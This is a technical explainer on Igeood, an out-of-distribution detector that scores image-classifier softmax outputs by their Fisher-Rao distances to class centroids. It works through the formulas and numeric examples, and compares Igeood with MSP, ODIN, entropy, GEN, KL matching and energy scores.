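The Fisher-Rao distance is measured between two distributions, but a test image has only one, its softmax output. Igeood measures the distance from this output to each class centroid, which comes from the training data. With ten classes, each image has ten distances, which Igeood combines into a single score.

### What a class centroid is

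Gomes and colleagues define the centroid of a class as the distribution with the smallest average Fisher-Rao distance to the outputs for that class's training images. If class $y$ has $N_y$ training images, then

$$\mu_y = \arg\min_{\mu\in\mathbb{R}^C}\; \frac{1}{N_y}\sum_{i:\,y_i=y} d\big(\mathrm{softmax}(f(x_i)/T),\;\mathrm{softmax}(\mu/T)\big)$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the vector of logits for image $x_i$. The result $\mu_y$ is also a vector of $C$ logits, and its softmax is the centroid. The sum runs over images with the label $y$, so a ship photograph counts towards the ship centroid even if the network mistakes it for a truck.

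Igeood's centroid is a kind of median, because it minimises the average distance to the points. "Centroid" more often refers to the point that minimises the average *squared* distance, and a correction to Skeptric's *Centroid of Points on the Surface of a Sphere* (2020) makes this distinction for points on a sphere. For example, if a network with two classes, ship and truck, gives five ship photographs ship probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.30, Igeood's centroid has a ship probability of 0.97, the middle value. Minimising the average squared distance would give 0.90, and averaging the probabilities would give 0.84. A few mislabelled or badly misclassified training images therefore have little effect on an Igeood centroid.

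KL matching, a detector that uses KL divergence to compare outputs with typical distributions, builds its references differently. According to pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.klmatching*, it averages the softmax outputs of all the images that the network assigns to a class, so it doesn't need labels and would count the fifth ship photograph as a truck.

A centroid does not measure how widely the outputs for its class are spread, so Igeood's output-level score does not adjust for differences in spread between classes.

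### Finding the centroids by gradient descent

Gomes and colleagues find the centroids by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts $\mu$ in the direction that reduces the average distance fastest. They adjust logits instead of probabilities, which is convenient because any $C$ real numbers are valid logits, whereas probabilities would have to stay non-negative and add up to 1 after every step.

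The search starts from the identity matrix, with one row of logits per class. The row for ship has a 1 in the ship position and 0 everywhere else. With ten classes at $T=1$, the softmax of this row gives ship a probability of only 0.23. Starting near the uniform distribution is useful because changes in the logits have little effect on a very confident distribution, so a search that started from one would move slowly.

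For one training output $p$ and the current centroid $q = \mathrm{softmax}(\mu/T)$, the slope of the distance with respect to the $j$-th logit is

$$\frac{\partial d}{\partial \mu_j} = -\frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{p_j q_j}-q_j\,\mathrm{BC}}{\sqrt{1-\mathrm{BC}^2}}$$

Gradient descent raises the logit of class $j$ if that class's share of the overlap, $\sqrt{p_j q_j}/\mathrm{BC}$, is greater than its probability $q_j$ in the current centroid. Otherwise it lowers the logit or leaves it unchanged.

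For example, take a three-class network at $T=1$ and a training output of (0.90, 0.08, 0.02). Using the first row of the identity matrix, (1, 0, 0), as logits gives the distribution (0.576, 0.212, 0.212), which is 0.829 from that output. The negative slopes of the distance with respect to the logits are 0.479, −0.158 and −0.320. A step with a learning rate of 0.1 adds 0.1 times these values to the logits, which become (1.048, −0.016, −0.032), and the distance falls to 0.793. With many training outputs, the step uses the average of their slopes.

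The slopes add up to zero because raising every logit equally does not change the softmax output. Ordinary gradient descent therefore keeps the sum of each centroid's logits at its starting value of 1. This sum does not affect any distance.

Gomes and colleagues give two learning rates for this procedure, 0.01 in one part of their appendix and 0.1 in another. Both parts specify 100 passes through the data, and the first also gives a batch size of 128. In the example, a rate of 0.01 would reduce the distance only from 0.829 to 0.825 in the first step. The difference should not matter if both runs converge, because the average distance has no false minima in the part of the sphere that represents distributions. But if a run stops early, the lower rate may leave the centroids too close to uniform, so anyone reimplementing the method should check that the average distance has stopped falling.

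### The minimum score and the sum score

The simplest way to combine the distances is to keep the smallest one. If $p(x)$ is the softmax output for image $x$ and $c_y$ is the centroid of class $y$, the minimum score is

$$S_{\min}(x) = \min_{y}\, d\big(p(x), c_y\big)$$

An image that resembles none of the classes should be far from even the nearest centroid, so a large minimum score suggests that it is OOD.

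Igeood instead adds up all the distances:

$$S_{\mathrm{sum}}(x) = \sum_{y=1}^{C} d\big(p(x), c_y\big)$$

Gomes and colleagues chose the sum because it detected OOD inputs slightly better in their experiments. They suggest that it uses extra information from the other classes.

The sum score works in the opposite direction from the minimum score, so a *small* sum suggests that an image is OOD. This follows from the range of the Fisher-Rao distance, which has a maximum of $\pi$. Suppose each of ten centroids is one-hot on its own class. A one-hot output is at distance 0 from one centroid and $\pi$ from the other nine, so its sum is $9\pi$, or 28.27. A uniform output is 2.498 from every centroid, so its sum is 24.98. The uniform output has the larger minimum score but the smaller sum, because its distance to every centroid is below the maximum.

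Igeood therefore flags an image if its sum is at or below a threshold $\delta$ and accepts it if the sum is higher. Software that expects larger values for OOD inputs needs the negative of the sum. Getting the sign wrong turns an AUROC of 92% into 8%, so an AUROC far below 50% is a good reason to check the sign.

### The algorithm, step by step

The developer carries out the first four steps once, before the detector goes into use:

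1. Choose a temperature $T$.
2. Run every training image through the classifier, and save its logits and its label.
3. For each class, start from the corresponding row of the identity matrix and use gradient descent to find the centroid at temperature $T$.
4. Compute the sum score for a set of in-distribution images, and set $\delta$ so that 95% of them score above it.

The detector carries out the remaining steps for each new image:

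5. Run the image through the classifier to get its logits.
6. Convert the logits into a softmax output at the same temperature $T$.
7. For each class, compute the Bhattacharyya coefficient between this output and the centroid, take its arccosine and double it.
8. Add up the distances, and flag the image if the total is at or below $\delta$.

The images in step 4 should be ones the network did not train on. Networks tend to be more confident about their training images, which usually means higher sums. A threshold based on those images would be too high, so the detector would flag more than 5% of new in-distribution inputs.

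### A worked example with three classes

Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and ships has the centroids in the first three rows of this table. The last two rows are its outputs for a cat photograph and a house number, at the same temperature.

| Distribution | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat centroid | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Dog centroid | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Ship centroid | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
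| Output for the cat photograph | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Output for the house number | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The overlap between the cat photograph's output and the cat centroid is

$$\mathrm{BC} = \sqrt{0.85\cdot0.90}+\sqrt{0.12\cdot0.08}+\sqrt{0.03\cdot0.02} = 0.875+0.098+0.024 = 0.997$$

and the distance is $2\arccos(\mathrm{BC}) = 0.152$. The other five distances come from the same calculation.

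| | Cat photograph | House number |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to cat centroid | 0.152 | 1.201 |
| Distance to dog centroid | 1.820 | 1.485 |
| Distance to ship centroid | 2.428 | 1.476 |
| Minimum score | 0.152 | 1.201 |
| Sum score | 4.400 | 4.162 |

The house number appears to be the unfamiliar image under both scores, because its minimum distance is larger and its sum of distances is smaller. The cat photograph is 1.049 closer to the cat centroid than the house number is, but 0.335 farther from the dog centroid and 0.952 farther from the ship centroid, so its sum is 0.238 higher. If 95% of in-distribution images had sums above 4.25, Igeood would accept the cat photograph and flag the house number.

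The two minimum scores differ by a factor of eight and the sums by only about 5%, but the larger gap alone doesn't make the minimum a better score. AUROC and TNR at 95% TPR depend on how a score ranks the images, so the sum can still separate the two groups well if in-distribution images rarely have lower sums than OOD images.

### Do the centroids represent their classes?

Gomes and colleagues tested the centroids by assigning each test image to the class with the nearest centroid. For two common image networks, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-BC-100, they compared the accuracy of this rule with that of the usual rule, which picks the class with the largest softmax probability.

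| Network and dataset | Largest probability | Nearest centroid |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 93.52% | 93.53% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 77.11% | 77.09% |
| ResNet-34, SVHN | 96.61% | 96.61% |
| DenseNet-BC-100, CIFAR-10 | 95.20% | 95.20% |
| DenseNet-BC-100, CIFAR-100 | 77.62% | 77.63% |
| DenseNet-BC-100, SVHN | 95.16% | 95.16% |

The CIFAR test sets have 10,000 images each, so the largest change, 0.02 percentage points, is a net difference of two images. The centroids are evidently well placed relative to one another. All the test images belonged to known classes, so we can't tell from this test whether OOD images are farther from the nearest centroid than in-distribution images are.

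### Nudging the input before scoring it

In the grey-box setting, where the detector may use gradients, Igeood can alter each image slightly before scoring it. The detector computes how the sum score changes with each input value, then moves every value by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x S_{\mathrm{sum}}(x)\big)$$

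The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every input value with a nonzero slope moves by the same amount. The detector then runs the altered image $\tilde{x}$ through the classifier and compares the resulting sum with the threshold. The technique resembles the fast gradient sign method, which makes adversarial images by shifting every pixel to increase the classifier's error.

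For small $\varepsilon$, the increase in the score is approximately

$$S_{\mathrm{sum}}(\tilde{x}) - S_{\mathrm{sum}}(x) \approx \varepsilon\sum_{k}\left|\frac{\partial S_{\mathrm{sum}}}{\partial x_k}\right|$$

where $k$ runs over the input values. Tiny changes can add up because there are so many of them. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, with $\varepsilon = 0.0012$, a setting in one of Gomes and colleagues' example commands, and an average absolute slope of 0.05, the score would rise by about 0.18.

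The nudge makes every image look more in-distribution, including OOD images. It improves detection only if the scores of in-distribution images are more sensitive to small changes in the input, and so tend to rise more than those of OOD images. The developer has to set the threshold using nudged images, since the old threshold would be too low. Gomes and colleagues found that the nudge improved Igeood only mildly, and they suggest treating it as a fine-tuning step. The nudge also requires a backward pass to compute the slopes and a second forward pass to score the altered image.

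### Keeping the temperature the same

The centroids and the test outputs must use the same temperature. An image with a logit of 8 for ship and 0 for the other nine classes has a ship probability of 0.997 at $T=1$ and 0.355 at $T=5$. The Fisher-Rao distance between these two outputs is 1.755, more than half the maximum, even though they come from the same logits. If a developer estimated the centroids at $T=1$ and scored new images at $T=5$, an ordinary ship could appear far from its own class.

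Changing the temperature therefore requires estimating the centroids again and changing the threshold. Applying the new temperature to the old centroid logits generally does not give the distribution with the smallest average distance to the new outputs. The saved training logits remain valid, so the training images do not have to go through the network again.

### Avoiding division by zero

The arccosine can cause numerical problems when two distributions are almost equal. The slope of $2\arccos(\mathrm{BC})$ with respect to BC is $-2/\sqrt{1-\mathrm{BC}^2}$. Its size is about 14 at BC = 0.99 and 141 at BC = 0.9999, and it grows without limit as BC approaches 1. The slope with respect to a centroid's logits stays finite because its numerator shrinks along with its denominator. But when BC equals 1, the computer has to divide zero by zero. This can happen while estimating a centroid or making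 small changes to an image.

Capping BC at 1 is enough for computing scores, but computing gradients requires a cap slightly below 1. In Detectors, a Python library of OOD detection methods from Igeood's first author, the Igeood score function has an `epsilon` parameter that defaults to $10^{-12}$. Small constants like this commonly prevent numerical failures. `epsilon` is separate from the library's `eps` setting, which controls the size of the input nudge.

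Developers who write their own guard also need to consider numerical precision. Single-precision arithmetic, which most neural networks use, rounds $1-10^{-12}$ to exactly 1, so a cap at that value does nothing. A cap of $1-10^{-7}$ works, and its only side effect is to raise distances below about 0.001 to that value.

### Running time and storage

Gomes and colleagues timed each part of the method with DenseNet-BC-100 on a single GPU and averaged five runs.

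| Operation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Saving the training logits, once | 83 s | 83 s |
| Estimating the centroids, once | 1.2 s | 11 s |
| Running the classifier, per image | 28 ms | 19 ms |
| Computing MSP, per image | 63 µs | 34 µs |
| Computing the Igeood sum score, per image | 66 µs | 171 µs |

Scoring an image takes 0.2% as long as the classifier's forward pass for CIFAR-10 and 0.9% as long for CIFAR-100. The two forward-pass times differ by 9 ms even though the networks have almost the same architecture, so the scoring time is much smaller than the variation between measurements. These figures are for the black-box version, without the nudge, which would add far more time because it needs extra passes through the network.

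A classifier with $C$ classes has $C$ centroids of $C$ logits each, so storage and arithmetic both grow with the square of the number of classes. CIFAR-10 takes 100 stored numbers, and ImageNet, with a thousand classes, takes a million. At four bytes each, a million numbers take up 4 MB, which matches the size of the Igeood centroid file for an ImageNet classifier in *ood-detection*, an online demonstration to which Igeood's first author contributed.

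### Available software

Gomes and colleagues released their experiment code and trained networks. A single command runs the black-box version by setting the nudge to 0. Their example for DenseNet on CIFAR-10 uses a temperature of 5.3.

Detectors is easier to use with other models and installs with `pip install detectors`. Its Igeood detector takes an existing classifier and is fitted to batches of labeled images. By default, the nudge is 0, which gives the black-box version, and the temperature is 1, so reproducing the published CIFAR-10 results requires changing the temperature before fitting the centroids.

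## What does the score notice that other output scores miss, and what does it overlook?

Igeood's sum score responds mainly to probability spread thinly over many classes. It hardly responds when two classes share all the probability, which is a strong warning sign under MSP. Both properties follow from the formulas alone. The derivations below about Igeood's scores are not in the paper by Gomes and colleagues, who compared their scores by experiment.

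### One-hot centroids

At $T=1$, a well-trained network gives most of its training images an output close to one-hot, so the class centroids are close to one-hot too. Suppose they are exactly one-hot. The distance from an output $p$ to the centroid of class $y$ is then $2\arccos\sqrt{p_y}$, and the minimum score is

$$S_{\min} = 2\arccos\sqrt{\max_y p_y}$$

This distance falls whenever the largest probability rises, so the minimum score ranks inputs exactly as maximum softmax probability (MSP) does, and estimating centroids would bring no benefit.

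The sum score behaves differently. Since $\arccos t = \pi/2 - \arcsin t$, it equals

$$S_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{y=1}^{C} 2\arccos\sqrt{p_y} = C\pi - 2\sum_{y=1}^{C}\arcsin\sqrt{p_y}$$

To find its maximum, consider what happens when two classes with probabilities $a$ and $b$ merge into one. Let $\alpha = \arcsin\sqrt a$ and $\beta = \arcsin\sqrt b$. Expanding the sine of the sum gives

$$\sin^2(\alpha+\beta) = a + b + 2\sqrt{ab}\,\cos(\alpha+\beta)$$

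Because $a+b\le 1$, the angle $\alpha+\beta$ is at most 90 degrees and its cosine is not negative. Therefore $\alpha+\beta \ge \arcsin\sqrt{a+b}$, so merging classes never increases the sum of arcsines. Merging until two classes remain leaves a sum of exactly $\pi/2$, so the sum score is at most $(C-1)\pi$. A distribution attains this maximum exactly when it puts all its probability on one or two classes.

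With three or more classes, the score reaches its minimum, $2C\arccos(1/\sqrt C)$, at the uniform distribution. Every class must have some probability at the minimum, because moving probability into a class that has none would lower the score. The slopes of the score with respect to each $p_y$, given by $-1/\sqrt{p_y(1-p_y)}$, must then be equal, which happens only if all the probabilities are equal.

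With three classes, the scores are as follows.

| Output | MSP | Minimum score | Sum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1.000 | 0 | 6.283 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.500 | 1.571 | 6.283 |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.800 | 0.927 | 5.923 |
| Uniform | 0.333 | 1.911 | 5.732 |

A low sum indicates an unfamiliar input, so the sum score ranks the output with 0.8 on one class as less familiar than an even tie. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) ranks them in the opposite order.

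The sum score can also separate outputs that MSP cannot. Suppose a ten-class network gives two images a ship probability of 0.99. If it puts the first image's remaining 0.01 on truck, the sum score is 28.27, the maximum. If it spreads the second image's remaining 0.01 evenly over the other nine classes, the sum is 27.87. The gap of 0.40 is 12% of the score's range, although the outputs differ only in where they put 1% of the probability. In general, spreading a small share $\varepsilon$ evenly over $k$ other classes lowers the sum by about $2\sqrt\varepsilon\,(\sqrt k - 1)$, which is zero for $k=1$ and grows with $k$.

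The sum score's failure to flag ties between classes is a weakness only when the input is out-of-distribution. A scrawled digit that could be a 4 or a 9 is in-distribution, and the sum score would rightly accept it. But it would also accept an unknown animal that looks half like a cat and half like a dog, because the output would be tied in the same way.

For a classifier with only two classes, the sum of distances to one-hot centroids is $\pi$ for every input, so it can't detect out-of-distribution inputs. Softer centroids help very little, because the distances from any output between the two centroids still add up to the length of the arc between them. Only outputs more extreme than the centroids get a higher sum, which makes them look more in-distribution. A two-class detector should use the minimum score instead.

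### Which classes share the probability

With one-hot centroids, the sum score doesn't depend on which class has which probability, and it uses no information from the training data. The score can distinguish a cat photograph with some probability on "dog" from one with the same probability on "ship" only if the centroids are softer.

The three centroids from the earlier cat-dog-ship example do so. The cat centroid gives dog 0.08 and ship 0.02. They can score two outputs that have the same MSP and the same entropy:

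| | Cat 0.6, dog 0.4 | Cat 0.6, ship 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to cat centroid | 0.837 | 1.204 |
| Distance to dog centroid | 1.222 | 2.514 |
| Distance to ship centroid | 2.741 | 1.507 |
| Minimum score | 0.837 | 1.204 |
| Sum score | 4.800 | 5.225 |

The minimum score ranks the cat-ship mixture as stranger, as intended. The sum score ranks the cat-dog mixture as stranger because its total is lower for that mixture. The cat and dog centroids are close together, so an output near one is near both. The sum score does use information from the other classes, as Gomes and colleagues suggest, but here that information produces the wrong ranking. If in-distribution images often fall between similar classes, the sum score will lose some accuracy this way, and it can beat the minimum score only by doing better on other inputs.

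### What temperature changes

Raising the temperature softens both the centroids and the outputs. The table shows the effect on five inputs, assuming ten classes and centroids that each come from a logit of 8 for their own class and 0 for the rest. The large-temperature column gives the limit of the sum multiplied by $T$ as $T$ grows.

| Input | Logits | Sum, T = 1 | Sum, T = 5 | T × sum, large T | Minimum, T = 1 | Minimum, T = 5 |
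|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 8, nine 0s | 27.57 | 8.43 | 32.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Very confident | 16, nine 0s | 28.05 | 15.05 | 52.8 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| Tie | 8, 8, eight 0s | 27.55 | 9.53 | 39.3 | 1.53 | 0.57 |
| Weak | 4, nine 0s | 26.03 | 6.82 | 26.4 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Flat | ten 0s | 23.88 | 6.33 | 24.0 | 2.39 | 0.63 |

At $T=1$ the sum score barely separates the tie from a typical output, with the tie only 0.02 lower. At $T=5$ the tie scores *higher* than a typical output, so it looks more in-distribution. It is farther from its own class's centroid, but it is also farther from those of the eight classes outside the tie, and there are more of those. A tie with smaller logits scores lower. Two logits of 5 give a sum of 7.60 at $T=5$, which is below a typical output but above a weak one.

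Temperature also makes the minimum score behave differently from MSP. At $T=5$, the very confident input has the largest minimum score of the five because its output is much sharper than any centroid. Unusual confidence can be a sign of an OOD input, since Hein and colleagues showed that logit gaps can grow without limit far from the training data. The minimum score can catch such an input, but it can also flag very clear in-distribution images. The sum score does the opposite and always accepts such an input.

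Published Igeood results use low temperatures. Gomes and colleagues searched temperatures between 1 and 1,000, and the best values for black-box Igeood were 5.3 for both CIFAR-10 networks, 2.1 and 1 for the CIFAR-100 networks, and 1.1 and 1 for the SVHN networks.

### The limit of large temperature

As $T$ grows, every output approaches the uniform distribution and all Fisher-Rao distances shrink towards zero. Their ratios approach a simple limit, however. If the logits of two outputs differ by $v_1,\dots,v_C$, a small step between them has squared length equal to the variance of $v_i/T$ under the current distribution. Near the uniform distribution, every class has weight $1/C$ in this variance, so

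$$d \approx \frac{1}{T}\sqrt{\frac1C\sum_{i=1}^{C}(v_i-\bar v)^2} = \frac{\lVert \tilde z - \tilde z'\rVert}{T\sqrt C}$$

where $\bar v$ is the plain average of the $v_i$, and $\tilde z$ and $\tilde z'$ are the two logit vectors after subtracting each one's own mean. The Fisher-Rao distance becomes the ordinary Euclidean distance between centred logits, divided by $T\sqrt C$.

We can check the approximation on the house number and the second image from the discussion of temperature. Their logits differ by $-1$, $-3$ and eight zeros, so the approximate distance is $0.917/T$. At $T=5$ this is 0.183, and the exact distance is 0.193. At $T=1$ it is 0.917, and the exact distance is 0.512, so the approximation is useless there.

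In this limit the ceiling of $\pi$ no longer matters. The sum score measures the total distance from the centred logits to the class centroids, and is lowest for inputs near the middle, where no class stands out. Doubling a large logit gap roughly doubles its contribution to the score, whereas at $T=1$ the score would barely change.

### ODIN: one probability at a high temperature

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced ODIN, which also relies on temperature but keeps only the largest probability:

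$$\mathrm{ODIN}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A low score suggests an OOD input. ODIN also alters each image slightly to raise this score, and Igeood later did the same with its own score. On a CIFAR-10 network, Liang and colleagues found that the score tended to change more steeply around in-distribution images than around OOD images with the same score. The alteration can therefore raise in-distribution scores more, which helps separate the two groups.

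They explain the effect of temperature with two averages over the classes other than the top one. $U_1$ is the average gap between the largest logit and the others, and $U_2$ is the average squared gap. For large $T$,

$$\mathrm{ODIN}(x) \approx \frac{1}{C - (C-1)\left(\dfrac{U_1}{T} - \dfrac{U_2}{2T^2}\right)}$$

The score rises with $U_1$ and falls with $U_2$. Liang and colleagues found that, among images with the same $U_1$, $U_2$ tended to be higher for in-distribution images. A dog photograph, for example, had a high logit for cat and much lower ones for car and truck, while an unrelated image had one high logit and nine similar ones. The $U_2$ term therefore hurts detection. Raising $T$ makes the term negligible, and increases beyond about $T=100$ made no difference.

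At that point ODIN without the nudge ranks inputs by $U_1$ alone. $U_1$ is the same quantity as LogitGap, which *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposed eight years later. According to its documentation, vathymut's Python implementation, *ood*, computes LogitGap as the largest logit minus the mean of the others.

Igeood's sum score uses $U_2$ in the opposite way. The squared length of the centred logit vector is

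$$\lVert\tilde z\rVert^2 = (C-1)\,U_2 - \frac{(C-1)^2}{C}\,U_1^2$$

so if two images have the same $U_1$, the one with the larger $U_2$ lies farther from the centre, which tends to raise its sum score. Suppose a dog photograph has logits of 8 for dog, 6 for cat and −0.75 for each of the other eight classes, and an unrelated image has 8 for dog and 0 for the other nine. Both have an average gap of 8. With the same ten centroids at $T=5$, the largest probability is 0.327 for the photograph and 0.355 for the unrelated image, which is the wrong order. The sum scores are 9.47 and 8.43, which is the right one.

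The best argument for the sum score is probably that it increases when logits vary a lot between the lower-ranked classes, as Liang and colleagues' measurements suggest they do for in-distribution images. For the same reason, a second high logit raises the sum whether or not the image belongs to a known class, so out-of-distribution images with two tied top classes can pass as in-distribution.

### Entropy and GEN: how spread out is the output?

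Shannon entropy measures the spread of a distribution without any reference to training outputs:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{C} p_i\log p_i$$

Entropy is 0 for a one-hot output and $\log C$ for a uniform one, so a high value suggests an OOD input. In the three-class table, entropy is 0.693 for the tie and 0.639 for (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The tie looks more suspicious under entropy, as it does under MSP, but the difference in entropy is small.

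Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, proposed a generalised entropy that gives small probabilities much more influence. DEEL-AI's *Generalized Entropy*, a software tutorial, gives the formula as

$$\mathrm{GEN}(p) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i^{\gamma}(1-p_i)^{\gamma}$$

where the sum covers the $k$ largest probabilities and the recommended $\gamma$ is 0.1. Raising a number to the power 0.1 shrinks differences drastically. A probability of one in a million adds 0.25 to GEN, while a probability of one half adds 0.87. The same one-in-a-million probability lowers Igeood's sum with one-hot centroids by just 0.002. Such sensitivity makes GEN vulnerable to noise in the smallest probabilities, which is the reason for leaving them out when there are many classes.

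Of these scores, GEN is the closest to Igeood's sum in which outputs it rates as suspicious. Using all three classes, it gives 0 for the one-hot output, 1.74 for the tie, 2.40 for (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and 2.58 for the uniform output. Like the sum, it rates the tie as less suspicious than (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), because it responds to how many classes have some probability. Unlike the sum, it clearly separates the tie from a one-hot output. It also needs no centroids or training data.

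### KL matching: templates with a different measure

KL matching is Igeood's closest relative in design. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) introduced it on the grounds that the typical shape of an output depends on the class. It stores a template $t_k$ for each class and scores an output by its KL divergence from the nearest one:

$$\mathrm{KLM}(p) = \min_k \sum_{i=1}^{C} p_i\log\frac{p_i}{t_{k,i}}$$

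A high score suggests an OOD input. The score suits classifiers with many similar classes, which often split their probability between those classes even on ordinary images. *Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) points out that this split lowers the maximum softmax probability (MSP) for in-distribution inputs, while a template already includes the expected split.

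The minimum score and KL matching therefore respond to the same kind of evidence. With the cat, dog and ship centroids as templates, KL matching gives 0.40 for the cat-dog mixture and 0.96 for the cat-ship mixture, so it ranks them in the same order as the minimum score does. The two scores differ mainly when a template gives a class almost zero probability, because that class can dominate the KL divergence but not the Fisher-Rao distance.

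The computation KL matching requires, like Igeood's, grows with the square of the number of classes. According to *Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection*, this is manageable with a thousand classes but prohibitive with tens of thousands. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, which introduced KL matching, concludes that it performs about as well as the maximum logit, which is much simpler to use.

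### Maximum logit and energy: keeping the overall level

The maximum logit is just $\max_i z_i$, and a low value suggests an OOD input. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a smoother version that combines all the logits, called the free energy:

$$E(x) = -T\log\sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{z_i/T}$$

In-distribution inputs should have low energy, so detectors usually compare the negative energy, $-E(x)$, with a threshold and flag low values.

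The maximum logit and the negative energy depend on the overall level of the logits. Adding a constant $c$ to all the logits raises both scores by $c$ but doesn't change MSP, ODIN, entropy, GEN, KL matching or either Igeood score.

At $T=1$ the connection is simple:

$$\log \mathrm{MSP}(x) = E(x) + \max_i z_i$$

Liu and colleagues use this identity to explain what MSP loses. In-distribution inputs tend to have a higher maximum logit and a lower energy, and these effects partly cancel when the two terms are added. In their example, a CIFAR-10 image and a house number have nearly indistinguishable largest probabilities, 1.0 and 0.99, but their negative energies are 11.19 and 7.11.

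Raising the temperature can't recover the overall level of the logits. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes a large $T$ as transforming the softmax score back to the logit space, but this is true only of the differences between logits. The large-temperature limit of the Fisher-Rao distance subtracts the mean logit, which removes the overall level.

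Liu and colleagues also argue that energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, because training lowers the energy of in-distribution images. Training steps do tend to lower the energy of images that the network already classifies correctly, but the loss doesn't require familiar images to have lower energy than unfamiliar ones. The loss depends only on the softmax output, so adding any constant to all of an image's logits would change its energy but not the loss.

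The overall level of the logits often helps. On a CIFAR-10 network, replacing MSP with energy lowered the average FPR95 over six OOD sets from 51.04% to 33.01%. Results were mixed on a set of textures, where FPR95 improved from 59.28% to 52.79% but AUROC worsened from 88.50% to 85.22%.

### The scores side by side

The next table lists these scores for the five ten-class inputs and a sixth, made by subtracting 4 from every logit of the typical input. ODIN uses $T=1{,}000$ without the nudge, and the other scores use $T=1$. GEN includes all ten classes, and KL matching uses the ten centroids as its templates.

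| Score | Suspicious if | Typical | Very confident | Tie | Weak | Flat | Typical, lowered by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Low | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.499 | 0.858 | 0.100 | 0.997 |
| ODIN | Low | 0.10072 | 0.10145 | 0.10064 | 0.10036 | 0.10000 | 0.10072 |
| Entropy | High | 0.027 | 0.000 | 0.705 | 0.719 | 2.303 | 0.027 |
| GEN | High | 4.60 | 2.07 | 5.09 | 6.74 | 7.86 | 4.60 |
| KL matching | High | 0 | 0.003 | 3.30 | 0.42 | 4.90 | 0 |
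| Igeood minimum | High | 0 | 0.11 | 1.53 | 0.66 | 2.39 | 0 |
| Igeood sum | Low | 27.57 | 28.05 | 27.55 | 26.03 | 23.88 | 27.57 |
| Maximum logit | Low | 8 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Negative energy | Low | 8.00 | 16.00 | 8.69 | 4.15 | 2.30 | 4.00 |

Every score rates the flat output as the most anomalous of the first five inputs, so the scores differ on the inputs in between. MSP, KL matching and the minimum score rate the tie as more anomalous than the weak input. ODIN, GEN, the sum score, the maximum logit and energy do the reverse, and entropy barely separates the two. Energy even rates the tie as less anomalous than a typical input, because a second large logit adds to the total.

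Igeood's sum score and GEN rank the first five inputs in the same order. GEN needs neither labelled images nor centroids, so the sum score is worth the extra work only if it performs better at higher temperatures or benefits from the differences between real centroids, which this symmetric example leaves out.

### What no softmax score can catch

No distance, temperature or set of centroids can separate two inputs with the same softmax output. If an OOD input produces an output typical of a known class, the detector will accept it.

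Access to the logits relaxes the limit slightly. In the table, only the maximum logit and energy separate the typical input from its lowered copy, and neither can be computed if a service returns only probabilities. *Detectors*, the documentation of the Python library PyTorch-OOD, accordingly lists probability-based and logit-based methods as separate families. Neither family can separate two images with identical logits.

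Exact matches are rare, but near matches are common when unknown classes resemble known ones. Liang and colleagues trained a network on 80 CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as OOD inputs. On those 20 classes, ODIN lowered FPR95 only from MSP's 84.1% to 81.1%, even with the input nudge. On cropped photographs from a different collection, it lowered FPR95 from MSP's 72.9% to 22.7%.

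## How well did it separate the two kinds of input in the original experiments?

In the black-box experiments that Gomes and colleagues published in 2022, the detector saw only the model's outputs. Igeood's sum score flagged 51.6% of out-of-distribution images on average while accepting 95% of in-distribution ones. Energy, its closest competitor, flagged 51.1%.

Gomes and colleagues believed they were the first to build an OOD detector on information geometry. Most recently, Nguyen, Bertrand and colleagues (2026) pursued the idea in *Fisher-Rao Sensitivity for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks* by measuring the local sensitivity of a network's predictions.

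### Networks, test sets and tuning

Gomes and colleagues trained two kinds of network, DenseNet-BC-100 and ResNet-34, on each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They tested each of the six classifiers on eight OOD sets. Two of the eight were the datasets from this trio that the classifier had not trained on. The other six were the same every time:

- **Tiny-ImageNet:** 10,000 photographs from 200 classes.
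- **LSUN:** 10,000 photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bridges.
- **Places365:** 36,500 photographs of scenes.
- **Textures:** 5,640 images of surface patterns.
- **Chars74K:** 7,705 letters and digits from photographs.
- **Gaussian noise:** 10,000 synthetic images of random pixels.

All images were 32 by 32 pixels after shrinking or cropping where necessary. Each test set has equal weight in the averages, whatever its size.

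The black-box comparison covers four scores: maximum softmax probability (MSP), ODIN without its input nudge, energy, and Igeood's sum score. MSP has no settings to tune. For each of the other three, Gomes and colleagues ran an automated search five times and kept the temperature that gave the highest TNR at 95% TPR on iSUN, an additional set of 8,925 scene photographs.

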